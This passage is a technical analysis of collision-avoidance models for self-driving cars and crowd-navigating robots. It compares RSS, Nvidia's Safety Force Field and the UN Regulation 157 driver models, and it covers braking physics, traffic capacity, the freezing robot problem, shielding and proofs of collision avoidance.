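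The model's only rule is that each road user must carry out its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before two claimed sets overlap and for as long as they overlap.

When one car follows another, the follower's gentlest permitted braking determines the front edge of its claimed set, and the leader's hardest possible braking determines the rear edge of its claimed set. RSS uses the same two limits. But the claimed sets cover every moment of the manoeuvre, so they also overlap when the cars would collide partway through braking. The model therefore avoids the hidden condition in the RSS formula.

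Nvidia's method also determines which vehicle must respond without recording which gap became unsafe last. It measures the overlap and tests how each possible action would change it. When one vehicle follows another, the follower must brake because that shrinks the overlap, while the leader may drive on because braking would enlarge it.

The largest differences from RSS are in the assumptions:

- **Hardest braking.** RSS uses a reasonable limit, which may be lower than what the car ahead can achieve. Nistér and colleagues expect the limit to be the physical maximum.
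- **Response time.** RSS includes it in the formula. The Safety Force Field leaves each developer to add a margin for its own delay, because a standard should govern what an outsider can observe, namely when the car starts to brake.
- **Pedestrians.** The safety procedure of an inattentive pedestrian can be to run in any direction as fast as possible. Safety then depends entirely on the assumed top speed.
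- **Right of way.** A separate layer of software handles it. The collision-avoidance layer makes the car brake for a pedestrian in its path whatever the traffic lights show.

If everyone must allow for their own response time, the model optimistically assumes that an oncoming human driver will start reacting early enough to make up for the delay. A driver at 15 m/s who takes a second to react travels 15 m in that time, and the basic constraint leaves no room for that distance. RSS, by contrast, adds a response time for both cars.

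Developers can widen the claimed sets to cover reaction time and control errors, but NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow*, a programming guide, shows that this option is off by default. The software in the guide accounts only for obstacles within 120 m. Two oncoming cars that are travelling at 30 m/s and brake at 4 m/s² need 225 m between them to stop, so with those values the software would respond to the other car too late.

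In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused Nvidia of imitating RSS with its own model, and wrote that Nvidia had approached it in 2018 about working together and then withdrawn. Nvidia's introduction cites a mathematical paper of its own dated 2017, the year RSS appeared. Whoever was first, both models are based on the same pair of braking limits.

### Model drivers in UN Regulation 157

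UN Regulation 157 instead uses assumptions about others to decide which crashes count against a machine. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h two years later. By June 2025, 59 countries and other parties applied it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025).

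The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. The regulation provides two simulated drivers as guidance for testing this. If a simulated driver crashes, regulators can treat the scenario as unpreventable, although according to the regulation a machine may sometimes do better.

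The first simulated driver can only brake. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the driver notices once the car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of that lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or 7.6 m/s², where *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). If this driver stays two seconds behind the car ahead, they can avoid hitting it when it suddenly brakes at up to 1 *g*.

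The second driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. If *v* is this driver's speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead, two gaps matter:

- Gentle braking begins below 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 4 m.
- Braking reaches the comfortable maximum of 4 m/s² at 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2 m.

The 0.75 is a reaction time in seconds, 6 m/s² is the driver's hardest braking, and 7 m/s² is the assumed hardest braking of the car ahead. Apart from the small margins at the end, both expressions have the same form as the RSS formula without the acceleration term. With both cars at 30 m/s, the driver starts to brake at a gap of 74.7 m, brakes at about 2 m/s² at 55 m, and reaches 4 m/s² at 35.2 m.

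A further check for immediate danger assumes that the other car will hold its speed. If a car at 20 m/s cuts in ahead of one at 30 m/s, the faster car's driver brakes harder than 4 m/s² once the gap is below 20 m, and at the full 6 m/s² once it is below 15.8 m.

| Model | Hardest braking by the car ahead | Braking in response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS, example values | 8 m/s² | At least 4 m/s² | 0.3 s |
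| Safety Force Field | Physical maximum | Set by the developer | Left to the developer |
| First UN driver | Up to 9.8 m/s² at a two-second gap | 7.6 m/s² | 1.15 s |
| Second UN driver | 7 m/s² | Up to 6 m/s² | 0.75 s |

The second driver's figure of 7 m/s² is low, since good tyres on a dry road allow harder braking. This matters less here than it would in RSS, because the figure affects when a simulated driver starts to brake and does not directly set the gap a real car must keep.

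Besides using simulated drivers, the regulation sets some requirements directly. The system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. At 60 km/h, the smallest permitted gap for a car is 26.7 m. The first simulated driver would need a gap of about 28 m to avoid a vehicle braking at 1 *g*, so a machine that keeps the minimum gap has to be slightly quicker than that driver.

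When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than *w*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *w* is the difference in speed in m/s. The regulation measures this when that car's front wheel is 30 cm over the line. The formula corresponds to waiting 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s². For a difference of 10 m/s, it gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. This requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement.

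The regulation also accounts for drivers who break the law. A system that wants to change lanes and detects no vehicle behind it must assume that a car is just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may change lanes only if that car's driver would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a system travelling at 100 km/h would need to detect vehicles about 81 m behind it, even if the assumed driver starts to brake after only 0.4 seconds.

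### What the road does to braking

A limit on braking depends on tyres and roads as well as drivers. Koopman and colleagues examined the physics behind the RSS formula and found that no single value for this limit works everywhere.

Friction between the tyres and the road limits how hard a car can brake. The largest friction force is *μN*, where *N* is the force that presses the car onto the road and *μ*, the coefficient of friction, depends on the tyres and the surface. On a flat road, braking therefore cannot exceed *μg*, which is 6.9 m/s² if *μ* is 0.7. Some materials have a *μ* above 1, so a 1 *g* limit on the leader's braking cannot be proved rigorously without restricting which tyres people fit.

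A car going downhill presses less firmly on the road, and gravity pulls it forwards. On a slope at angle *θ*, the best possible braking is *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*). With a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.7, a 10% slope reduces it from 6.9 to 5.9 m/s². If ice reduces *μ* to 0.1 on the same slope, the best possible braking is zero, and a car with its brakes fully on slides down at constant speed.

Curves also reduce the grip available for braking, because the tyres must supply the force that turns the car. On a flat bend of radius *r*, the maximum braking deceleration is √((*μg*)² − (*v*²/*r*)²). At 20 m/s on a bend of radius 80 m, turning takes 5 m/s², which leaves 4.7 of the original 6.9 m/s² for braking.

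Koopman and colleagues add many smaller effects. The car ahead may have better brakes or tyres than its maker fitted, while the following car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, even on the same stretch of road. After snow, the leader might brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

To show the combined effect, they calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3 *g* during it. Each figure, in metres, is the worst case for its range of braking:

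| Leader's hardest braking | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1 *g* | 0.3–0.4 *g* | 0.6–1.0 *g* | Over 1 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 *g* | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Over 1 *g* | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

When both cars have good grip, the follower needs a gap of 40.5 m, or 1.6 seconds of driving. If the follower is on ice and the leader is not, it needs 695.3 m, or 28 seconds. A machine that always kept 40.5 m would be unsafe in winter, while always keeping 727 m would be safe in all these conditions, but other drivers would not tolerate it on a warm summer day.

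The distance depends much more on the follower's grip than on the leader's braking. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the leader's braking, so the leader can stop dead, yet this adds only 32 m to the row above. Moving along the middle row from the best grip for the follower to the worst multiplies the distance by more than forty. A machine can therefore drive normally while assuming close to the worst about the brakes of the car ahead, but not while assuming the worst about its own grip.

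### Limits set by regulators

One reply is for the law to set the numbers. Germany's rules for self-driving vehicles allow a car to assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². With the earlier example values, this requires a gap of 81.1 m at 30 m/s, 11 m more than with a limit of 8 m/s². A published figure gives every manufacturer the same target and lets the public debate the choice, and 10 m/s² covers almost any ordinary car. But the rule sets only the limit that adds less to the gap when chosen cautiously, and the machine must still determine how hard it can brake.

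Newer UN rules seem to be moving away from fixed numbers. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two regulations, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from FIA, the international motoring federation. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, run credible tests, present evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it on the road.

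Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the March draft of the global technical regulation relied on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. Under that approach, a manufacturer would largely choose its own assumptions about other road users and defend them to an authority. IEEE 3321 could help with the choice, but two manufacturers could still defend different numbers for the same road. Each country must also write the regulation into its own law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

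### Limits that change with the conditions

Koopman and colleagues prefer to let the values vary. They propose splitting a vehicle's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions it is designed for, into many small regions, such as dry, flat motorway at 54–56 mph or a steep hill with ice. Within each region the road and the vehicles have known limits, so engineers can prove that the matching RSS distance is safe and test the worst case on a track. The car switches between regions as conditions change.

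A separate region is worthwhile only if it permits a much shorter gap in a common situation and the car can detect when it is in that region. The car might brake lightly from time to time to check its grip. It must also switch regions early, because a car 40.5 m behind another needs a gap of nearly 700 m once it reaches ice, and by then it cannot slow down enough to create one. The car should therefore slow before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice.

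Another option is to treat the limits as probabilities, for example by choosing a gap long enough for all but one in a million emergency stops. Koopman and colleagues reject this for the formula itself. They argue that putting statistical distributions into RSS would lose much of the benefit of a proof, and that cutting a distribution off at a supposed worst case "simply buries the problem".

They use probability to choose the region instead. The method is *Bayesian*, meaning that the car begins with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. In the middle of the night, for example, the car could start with a low estimate of the risk that a parked vehicle hides a child about to run out, and raise it when children are nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would treat a child as likely to follow and slow to a crawl.

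This keeps the proofs intact but makes them depend on the car choosing the right region. If a car chose wrongly once in 10,000 hours, and one wrong choice in 1,000 ended in a death, there would be one death in 10 million hours even if every proof were perfect. That is a hundred times the target rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work. In the meantime, they suggest that a car could stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, because at that speed it can stop quickly and collisions with pedestrians are rarely fatal, and drive faster only in regions that engineers have already validated.

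## Usefulness: how much caution stops the machine from doing its job?

A car that never exceeded 20 km/h would rarely kill anyone, but few people would use it to travel between cities. A safety model is too cautious to be useful when it forbids actions that the machine needs to take to do its job and that most people would consider safe enough.

Koopman and colleagues use the word *permissiveness* for how freely a system can operate within its safety constraints. Low permissiveness is sometimes appropriate, as when a car keeps a very long gap on ice. Judging whether a model is too cautious therefore requires a comparison, usually with competent human drivers in the same conditions. The comparison can cover the gaps the machine keeps, its journey times, the number of vehicles a road carries, and how often the machine brakes needlessly or fails to finish its trip. A car can do well on one measure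 and poorly on another. For example, one that keeps a long gap may arrive almost as soon as its neighbours while taking up twice as much road.

### How many cars fit into a lane

The number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour is 3,600 times their speed in m/s, divided by the length of road that each one occupies. That length is the gap plus the vehicle itself. For 5 m cars at 30 m/s that keep exactly the RSS safe distance, with the earlier example values for response time and acceleration, the results are:

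| Leader's hardest braking | Follower's minimum braking | Gap | Gap in seconds | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 126.1 m | 4.2 | 820 |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 108.9 m | 3.6 | 950 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 69.9 m | 2.3 | 1,440 |
| 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 46.5 m | 1.5 | 2,100 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 30.9 m | 1.0 | 3,010 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 11.4 m | 0.4 | 6,600 |

The inventors of RSS rejected a 45 m gap at this speed as too defensive. Yet that gap would let 2,160 cars an hour through, 50% more than the 1,440 that the example values allow. With those values, RSS is therefore too defensive for a busy motorway by its inventors' own standard.

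Raising only the follower's minimum braking from 3 to 8 m/s² multiplies the flow by seven. At 8 m/s² the cars are 0.4 seconds apart, which most people would call tailgating. The proof that they will not collide still holds, but it now relies on the follower braking almost as hard as a car can, within 0.3 seconds. If worn tyres limited the follower to 6.9 m/s², it would need a gap of 20.7 m instead of 11.4 m. Claims that RSS does or doesn't block traffic therefore mean little without the numbers that a developer or regulator has chosen.

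Speed matters too, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the example values, a lane carries about 1,840 cars an hour at 20 m/s and 2,270 at 10 m/s. The flow is highest at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. If demand for the lane is 1,800 cars an hour and all of them follow the rule, they cannot travel faster than about 21 m/s. A 30 km trip then takes 24 minutes instead of 17.

### Cutting in and merging

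Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. Althoff and Lösch asked whether a guaranteed safe distance is short enough for present traffic. They noted that earlier research had not considered how merging vehicles affect safety when a car keeps that distance.

A car that keeps the RSS gap loses little time when others cut in. Suppose another car moves into the middle of a 69.9 m gap, leaving 32.5 m between it and the follower. The follower can restore a safe distance by braking at 2 m/s² for 2.2 seconds, which slows it from 108 to 92 km/h. If the newcomer then falls back to a full RSS gap as well, the follower ends up 75 m further back, which delays it by 2.5 seconds. One such cut-in every minute would lengthen its journey by about 4%. Drivers behind the follower may mind more, since they also have to brake each time.

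Merging is harder. To enter a lane at the speed of the traffic, a machine needs a safe gap in front, another behind, and room for itself, which adds up to 144.8 m with the example values. Cars following one another at the minimum RSS distance leave only 69.9 m between them. If every car obeyed RSS and the lane were full, no machine could merge at that speed until a car already in the lane made room.

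Under RSS, a merging car may creep a little over half a metre across the line and wait there for another driver to let it in, as in the earlier cut-in example. But RSS does not require anyone to make room, so in dense traffic the car depends on other drivers' goodwill.

### Measurements of traffic

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, simulated roads with varying shares of cars that had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. With a suitable driving strategy, each extra percentage point of such cars raised the road's capacity by about 0.3%. These cars did not have to keep an RSS distance, however, so the result shows only that automation can raise capacity when no worst-case guarantee is required.

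According to Connected Automated Driving's *EU Flagship project explores the diverse impacts of automated driving*, a European Union project expects automated driving to increase travel times by 0–4% because of changes in target speeds and routes. The project also expects a new type of accident, in which an automated vehicle cannot continue and slows down or stops before its human driver takes over. It estimates that these would make up 0.3% of motorway accidents if 30% of vehicles were automated.

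Fitting a model's limits to recorded human driving can help avoid excess caution, but it does not settle how cautious the model should be. Hasuo's example values come from such a study, yet they require a much longer gap than ordinary motorway drivers keep. Loosening the limits until those drivers' gaps satisfy the model could easily make it too permissive, since more than a third of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked broke even a lenient safe-distance rule.

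Another approach is to compare how the models react to danger. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares RSS with three other models in motorway scenarios: the two driver models in the original version of UN Regulation 157 and the Fuzzy Safety Model, which the same researchers had proposed. RSS and the two regulation models treat braking as either off or on. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes gently while the danger is still developing, as a defensive human driver would.

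This anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable. The researchers tested how well each model classified situations from real traffic and found theirs the most suitable. Their model, the second of the two UN drivers described earlier, went into the proposal for amending the regulation.

Braking early also requires long gaps. At 30 m/s, the UN regulation's simulated driver starts to brake when the gap falls below 74.7 m. The regulation uses this driver only to judge tests, but if every car kept that gap at that speed, a lane would carry about 1,360 vehicles an hour, slightly fewer than under RSS with the example values. Much of the difference between the two models is in how hard the car brakes when the gap is short. At 55 m, the UN driver brakes at about 2 m/s², while RSS requires at least 4 m/s².

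Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of everyday driving and found that people changing lanes often leave less distance to a vehicle approaching in the next lane than Regulation 157 requires of machines.

Suppose a machine travelling at 100 km/h wants to enter a lane where cars move at the same speed with gaps of 1.5 seconds, or 41.7 m. The machine is 5 m long and must leave one second's travel, or 27.8 m, behind it, so it would end up 8.9 m from the car in front. That is too close, so it has to wait for an unusually large gap and may miss its exit. Human drivers often manage to merge because they accept a short gap for a few seconds and then let it grow.

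### The freezing robot

Robots that move among pedestrians can get stuck in a similar way. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, examined the *freezing robot problem*, which he and Andreas Krause had described in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

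Uncertainty is only part of the problem, so better predictions alone would not solve it. A planner that doesn't know where people will go has to keep clear of everywhere they might be. The further ahead it looks, the larger these areas become, until together they cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

Trautman showed that they would not. His argument starts from a planner that picks the path *r* with the lowest expected cost

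*J*(*r*) = ∫ *c*(*r*, *p*₁, …, *pₙ*) *P*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ* | *z*) d*p*

where *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the paths of the *n* people nearby, *z* is what the robot has observed, and the cost *c* combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Now suppose the planner knows exactly where everybody will walk. The integral disappears, and the cost is simply *c*(*r*, *p*₁, …, *pₙ*) for one fixed set of paths. In a room of fixed size, these paths leave less and less free floor as *n* grows, so even the best route gets worse. Uncertainty about the paths only adds to the places the robot has to avoid.

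A robot can freeze because its planner ignores how people react to it. Suppose five people, each 60 cm wide, walk side by side along a corridor 4 m wide. They leave 1 m free, but it is split into six gaps of about 17 cm. A robot 50 cm wide that treats their paths as fixed can't get past, however well it predicts them. In reality, the people would move closer together and let it through.

The planner could instead assume that everyone will get out of the way, but Trautman warns that such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths jointly. The method starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then takes each possible combination of paths and, for every pair at every moment, multiplies its probability by

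1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²))

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much space they need, and *α* sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance *h* and 0.99 at three times that distance. Combinations in which everyone keeps apart become the most probable, including those in which people step aside for the robot.

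The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination and recalculates as it moves. If somebody fails to give way, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

### A robot in a cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtimes over about three months. A robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while overhead cameras tracked the customers. The researchers completed 488 runs. If the robot came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

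| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts everyone jointly, with one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts everyone jointly, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation often failed while still moving. It found no way through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions.

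These overall percentages exaggerate the benefit of cooperation, because the cooperative planners had a larger share of their runs in thin crowds. Reweighting the published counts to match the crowds the first planner faced raises the 28% to about 42% and the 19% to about 32%. The best planner then looks twice as safe as the first, instead of three times as safe. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners consistently failed.

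The researchers also tried a much simpler planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that seemed safe for the next half second and stopped if no speed did. It was never unsafe, but once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, it did not move until the crowd thinned out. No other self-driving planner had a perfect safety record, and the best of the others needed an emergency stop in about a fifth of its runs.

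Human operators with a remote control completed 85 runs safely, so the task was possible. However, an operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run and probably influenced the crowd, which weakens the comparison.

Later work has tried to prevent robots from freezing. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) designed *Frozone* to predict where pedestrians will walk, mark out a zone in which the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steer the robot around it. They report over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios than with earlier methods. Steering around a crowd helps less when the crowd fills the corridor, and neither approach comes with a proof that the robot will ever reach its goal.

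### Braking earlier and more gently

Another way to make caution tolerable is to soften the machine's response. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, waits until a crash is close and then brakes very hard, at up to 1.5 *g* in some cars. Braking this hard on a false alarm is frightening and could cause a rear-end crash, so engineers tune these systems to avoid false alarms, even though they then miss some real dangers.

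A false alarm would cause only a mild slowdown in the gentler system that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed for human-driven cars, which brakes sooner and builds up the force gradually. Engineers could therefore make it more sensitive and use it at higher speeds. The system limits *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a car at speed *v* increases its braking at a steady rate *j* until it reaches *b*. This takes *T* = *b*/*j* seconds, and the car needs

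*vT* − *jT*³/6 + (*v* − *jT*²/2)²/(2*b*)

metres to stop, provided it is still moving when it reaches full braking. Subtracting the leader's stopping distance gives the safe distance. For two 5 m cars at 30 m/s, with *b* at 4 m/s², the leader's limit at 8 m/s² and no response time, gentler braking has a clear price:

| Time to build up full braking | Safe distance | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
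| None | 56.3 m | 1,760 |
| 1 second | 71.1 m | 1,420 |
| 2 seconds | 85.6 m | 1,190 |

Drivers could turn the system off with a button, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected few to do so. They compared it with electronic stability control, an anti-skid system that most drivers never notice. Their expectation seems optimistic with these numbers. A driver 45 m behind another car at 30 m/s is already more defensive than most, by the inventors' account, but would be 26 m too close under the one-second setting, and the car would start to brake. For that gap to count as safe, the system would have to be set to brake at about 5.2 m/s².

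The inventors also estimated, based on what the sensors would allow, that the system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. According to crash data, existing emergency braking had cut such crashes with injuries by 64%. The 99% estimate can hold only for drivers who leave the system on.

### Relying on people to react

A safety model can also require shorter gaps by assuming that other people will help to avoid a crash. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does this with a *shield*, software that checks each of an ordinary planner's actions and replaces the dangerous ones.

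The designer specifies a backup action for the robot that people would expect, such as braking gradually in a straight line. The designer also specifies a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at or above some modest rate while steering a little to either side. Before each step, the shield calculates every position the two could reach if the robot took the proposed action and both then used their backups. If they would always come to rest without touching, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise the robot takes its backup action.

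Suppose a robot car needs four seconds to cross a junction, and a driver 30 m away is approaching at 10 m/s. If the driver doesn't slow down, they will arrive in three seconds, so a robot that assumes no braking will wait. A shield that assumes the driver will brake at 2 m/s² or harder lets the robot go, because the driver would then stop within 25 m.

The robot saves time, but it now depends on the driver's attention. If the driver looks away for one second before braking, they reach the junction after about 3.8 seconds, still moving at 16 km/h, while the robot is in the way. RSS builds a response time into its formulas for this reason. A designer could add one here too, but the robot would then wait longer.

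Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulations of merging, crossing a junction and turning across traffic. They combined it with a planner that ignored other road users and drove straight for its goal. In runs with simulated humans, 100 for each result, the shielded robot was always safe and took only slightly longer than the same planner without the shield. It was also much faster than a conventional planner, which predicted people's movements and tried to avoid them but still had some collisions.

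The shielded robot did less well with 18 real people, who steered by keyboard. It was still much faster than the conventional planner, but somewhat less safe. The researchers had set the shield's assumptions as aggressively as they could without causing crashes with the simulated humans, and real people did not always behave like the simulated ones. More cautious settings would probably have prevented some of the crashes with real people, but also slowed the robot.

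The choice of backup action also affects usefulness. Braking to a stop can leave the robot in the middle of a junction. When the researchers changed the backup so that the robot drove clear before braking, it never stopped in the junction, and its trips took only slightly longer.

### Learning how much each driver contributes

Shielding relies on a designer's guess about how people react. Cosner, Chen and colleagues tried to learn from recorded driving how people divide the work of avoiding a collision (*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, 2023).

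The method uses a *control barrier function*, a safety margin *h* that must never fall below zero. In the tests, *h* is roughly the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if both carry on as they are, minus 40 cm. It may shrink at a rate of at most half its current value per second, so if *h* is 4 m, it may shrink at up to 2 m/s.

Suppose *h* would shrink at 3 m/s if neither driver did anything, and together the drivers must reduce this rate by 1 m/s. With an even split, each driver is responsible for 0.5 m/s. A learned split might assign 0.8 m/s to the rear driver and 0.2 m/s to the front driver, because people expect the rear driver to do more. *h* stays above zero as long as the shares add up to at least 1 m/s and each driver contributes their share. Under a worst-case rule, the machine must contribute the full 1 m/s, plus enough to cancel out the most harmful thing the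 other driver could do.

Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from Boston to set the shares based on the cars' positions and speeds and the road layout. They then tested each rule in 120 simulated ten-second scenes, with a planner they had deliberately made too aggressive.

| Measure | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that violates the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
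| Scenes with a safety violation | 1 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance covered (score) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The worst-case rule conflicts with nearly half of ordinary driving, which is good evidence that it is too cautious. With learned shares, the car went 6% further than under that rule, with the same number of safety violations. It is much less certain that learned shares are safer than an even split, because a difference of two scenes in 120 could easily be chance. The even split also needs no training data and let the car go slightly further than learned shares did.

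These rules give up protection from drivers who don't do their part, because the proof covers only situations in which everyone contributes at least their share. A network that learns the shares from recordings can also learn drivers' bad habits. If most drivers in a city force their way in at junctions, the learned rule may treat this as normal and leave more of the braking to others. Cosner and colleagues trained and tested their method on interactions between vehicles, without pedestrians, and left out cars whose directions differed by more than 100 degrees, which excludes most oncoming traffic.

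## Proving that the rules prevent collisions

A driver can make a crash unavoidable well before it happens. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is approaching a stationary lorry and has no room to swerve. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 56.25 m to stop. Once it gets closer than that without braking, it will hit the lorry, although the impact may be nearly two seconds away.

This is the "butterfly effect" that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to avoid. A planner could look for such effects by searching ahead, but the search quickly becomes too large. With ten possible accelerations lengthwise and ten sideways, the car has 100 possible actions at each step, and 100ᵀ sequences of actions over T steps. Ten steps give 10²⁰ sequences, without counting what other drivers might do.

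### One lane, step by step

RSS replaces this search with its invariant, that the car can still avoid a crash by responding properly. The proof for a single lane is an *induction*, which shows that obeying the rules always brings the car back to a state where the same argument applies:

1. The follower is stationary at first. The rules forbid it to start while the gap is unsafe, so the gap is safe when it sets off.
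2. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it could shrink to nothing.
3. If the gap does become unsafe, it is exactly equal to the safe distance at that moment. By definition, a follower that responds properly from there will not hit the leader, provided the leader brakes no harder than the assumed limit.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again, which leads back to step 2, or when the follower stops. A stopped follower must wait for a safe gap, which leads back to step 1.

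These steps cover a drive of any length. The follower can take a new response time whenever the gap becomes unsafe again, because the safe distance always includes room for one.

The induction relies on the definition of a safe distance, not the formula for it, so it holds even when the formula's unstated condition on braking fails. But a car that uses the formula in that case may leave too short a gap in step 3, which would void the guarantee.

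The result also holds if only the follower obeys the rules, provided the leader never reverses or brakes harder than the limit. For example, the leader can tailgate the car ahead of it without undermining the follower's guarantee, as long as it does not crash and stop dead.

### Checking one car at a time

On a busy road, the car repeats this check separately for each neighbour and then obeys all the resulting limits, so ten neighbours require ten short calculations. Considering all the neighbours together would be far harder. Six numbers describe each car's position, speed and acceleration, lengthwise and sideways. Even if each number could take only ten values, ten cars could be in 10⁶⁰ states.

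Separate checks work only if the duties never contradict one another. Suppose a car is too close to the one ahead while its neighbours on both sides drift towards it. It must brake, must not move left and must not move right, and it can meet all three duties by braking in a straight line. If the rules required a car to move away from any neighbour that came too close, the same car would have to move both left and right. RSS avoids this conflict by limiting a car's movement along and across its own route.

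Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require that a leading car brake no harder than *B*, so obeying the lowest limit on acceleration is not always enough. A car in the middle of a line may have to brake at *b* or more for the car ahead, but at no more than *B* for the car behind.

The rules require a self-driving car to brake at *b* or more, and they let drivers behind it assume that it never brakes harder than *B*. The car can obey both rules only if *b* is no greater than *B*, a condition that the safe-distance formula also needs. For example, a car that must brake at 8 m/s² or more cannot also keep to a maximum of 7 m/s².

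The proof needs more care at junctions because sideways on one route may be forwards on another. A car could have one duty to continue straight along the main road and another to keep to the middle of a side road. RSS turns each duty into limits on braking along and across the car's own route. The 2017 paper says that it is then "easy to verify" that the induction still works, but does not include the proof.

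### If everybody complied

For parallel lanes, the proof of utopia (no collisions if all road users follow the rules) applies the same induction to every pair of cars. Once the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both unsafe, the proper response stops the movement that created the danger until the situation is safe again or the cars are no longer approaching each other.

Proving that the rules prevent collisions is a good way to catch mistakes in them, but it is weak evidence that they are sensible, because a rule that kept every car parked would also prevent collisions.

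The theorem becomes harder to prove when road users cannot see each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to show that road users who follow the rules for hidden places behave as if they could see everyone. This time the induction is on distance. Two road users 10 cm apart can surely see each other, so the claim holds for them. The next step is to assume that the claim holds for every pair less than some distance *d* apart, and consider two road users at distance *d* who are hidden from each other.

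The next step in the proof is that a third road user must be blocking the view. This road user is closer to each of the first two than they are to each other, so the claim already covers its interactions with both. In the proof, this implies that the first two must also respond properly to each other.

But the paper's first example of a blocked view is a junction where a building or fence hides the traffic. The argument through a third road user fails here, because a building has no duties. A fence also undermines the starting point, because two people can stand 10 cm apart on either side of one without seeing each other. And a car may be out of sight with nothing in the way, because it is beyond the range of the sensors.

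A different argument can probably still prove the theorem. It starts from the first moment when someone fails to respond properly to a hidden road user. Until then, everyone has responded properly and kept to the speed limits for hidden places, so the situation is not one of the "unreasonable" ones that drivers may ignore. The rules therefore already require a response to a possible road user in that place, and anyone who obeys them responds. The argument is the same whether a bus or a building blocks the view.

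A complete proof along these lines would still have to deal with how RSS defines those speed limits. They apply to a road user's average speed between the start of the danger and the moment the road user comes into view, and nobody can know that average in advance. A limit on speed at every moment would be easier to use in a proof.

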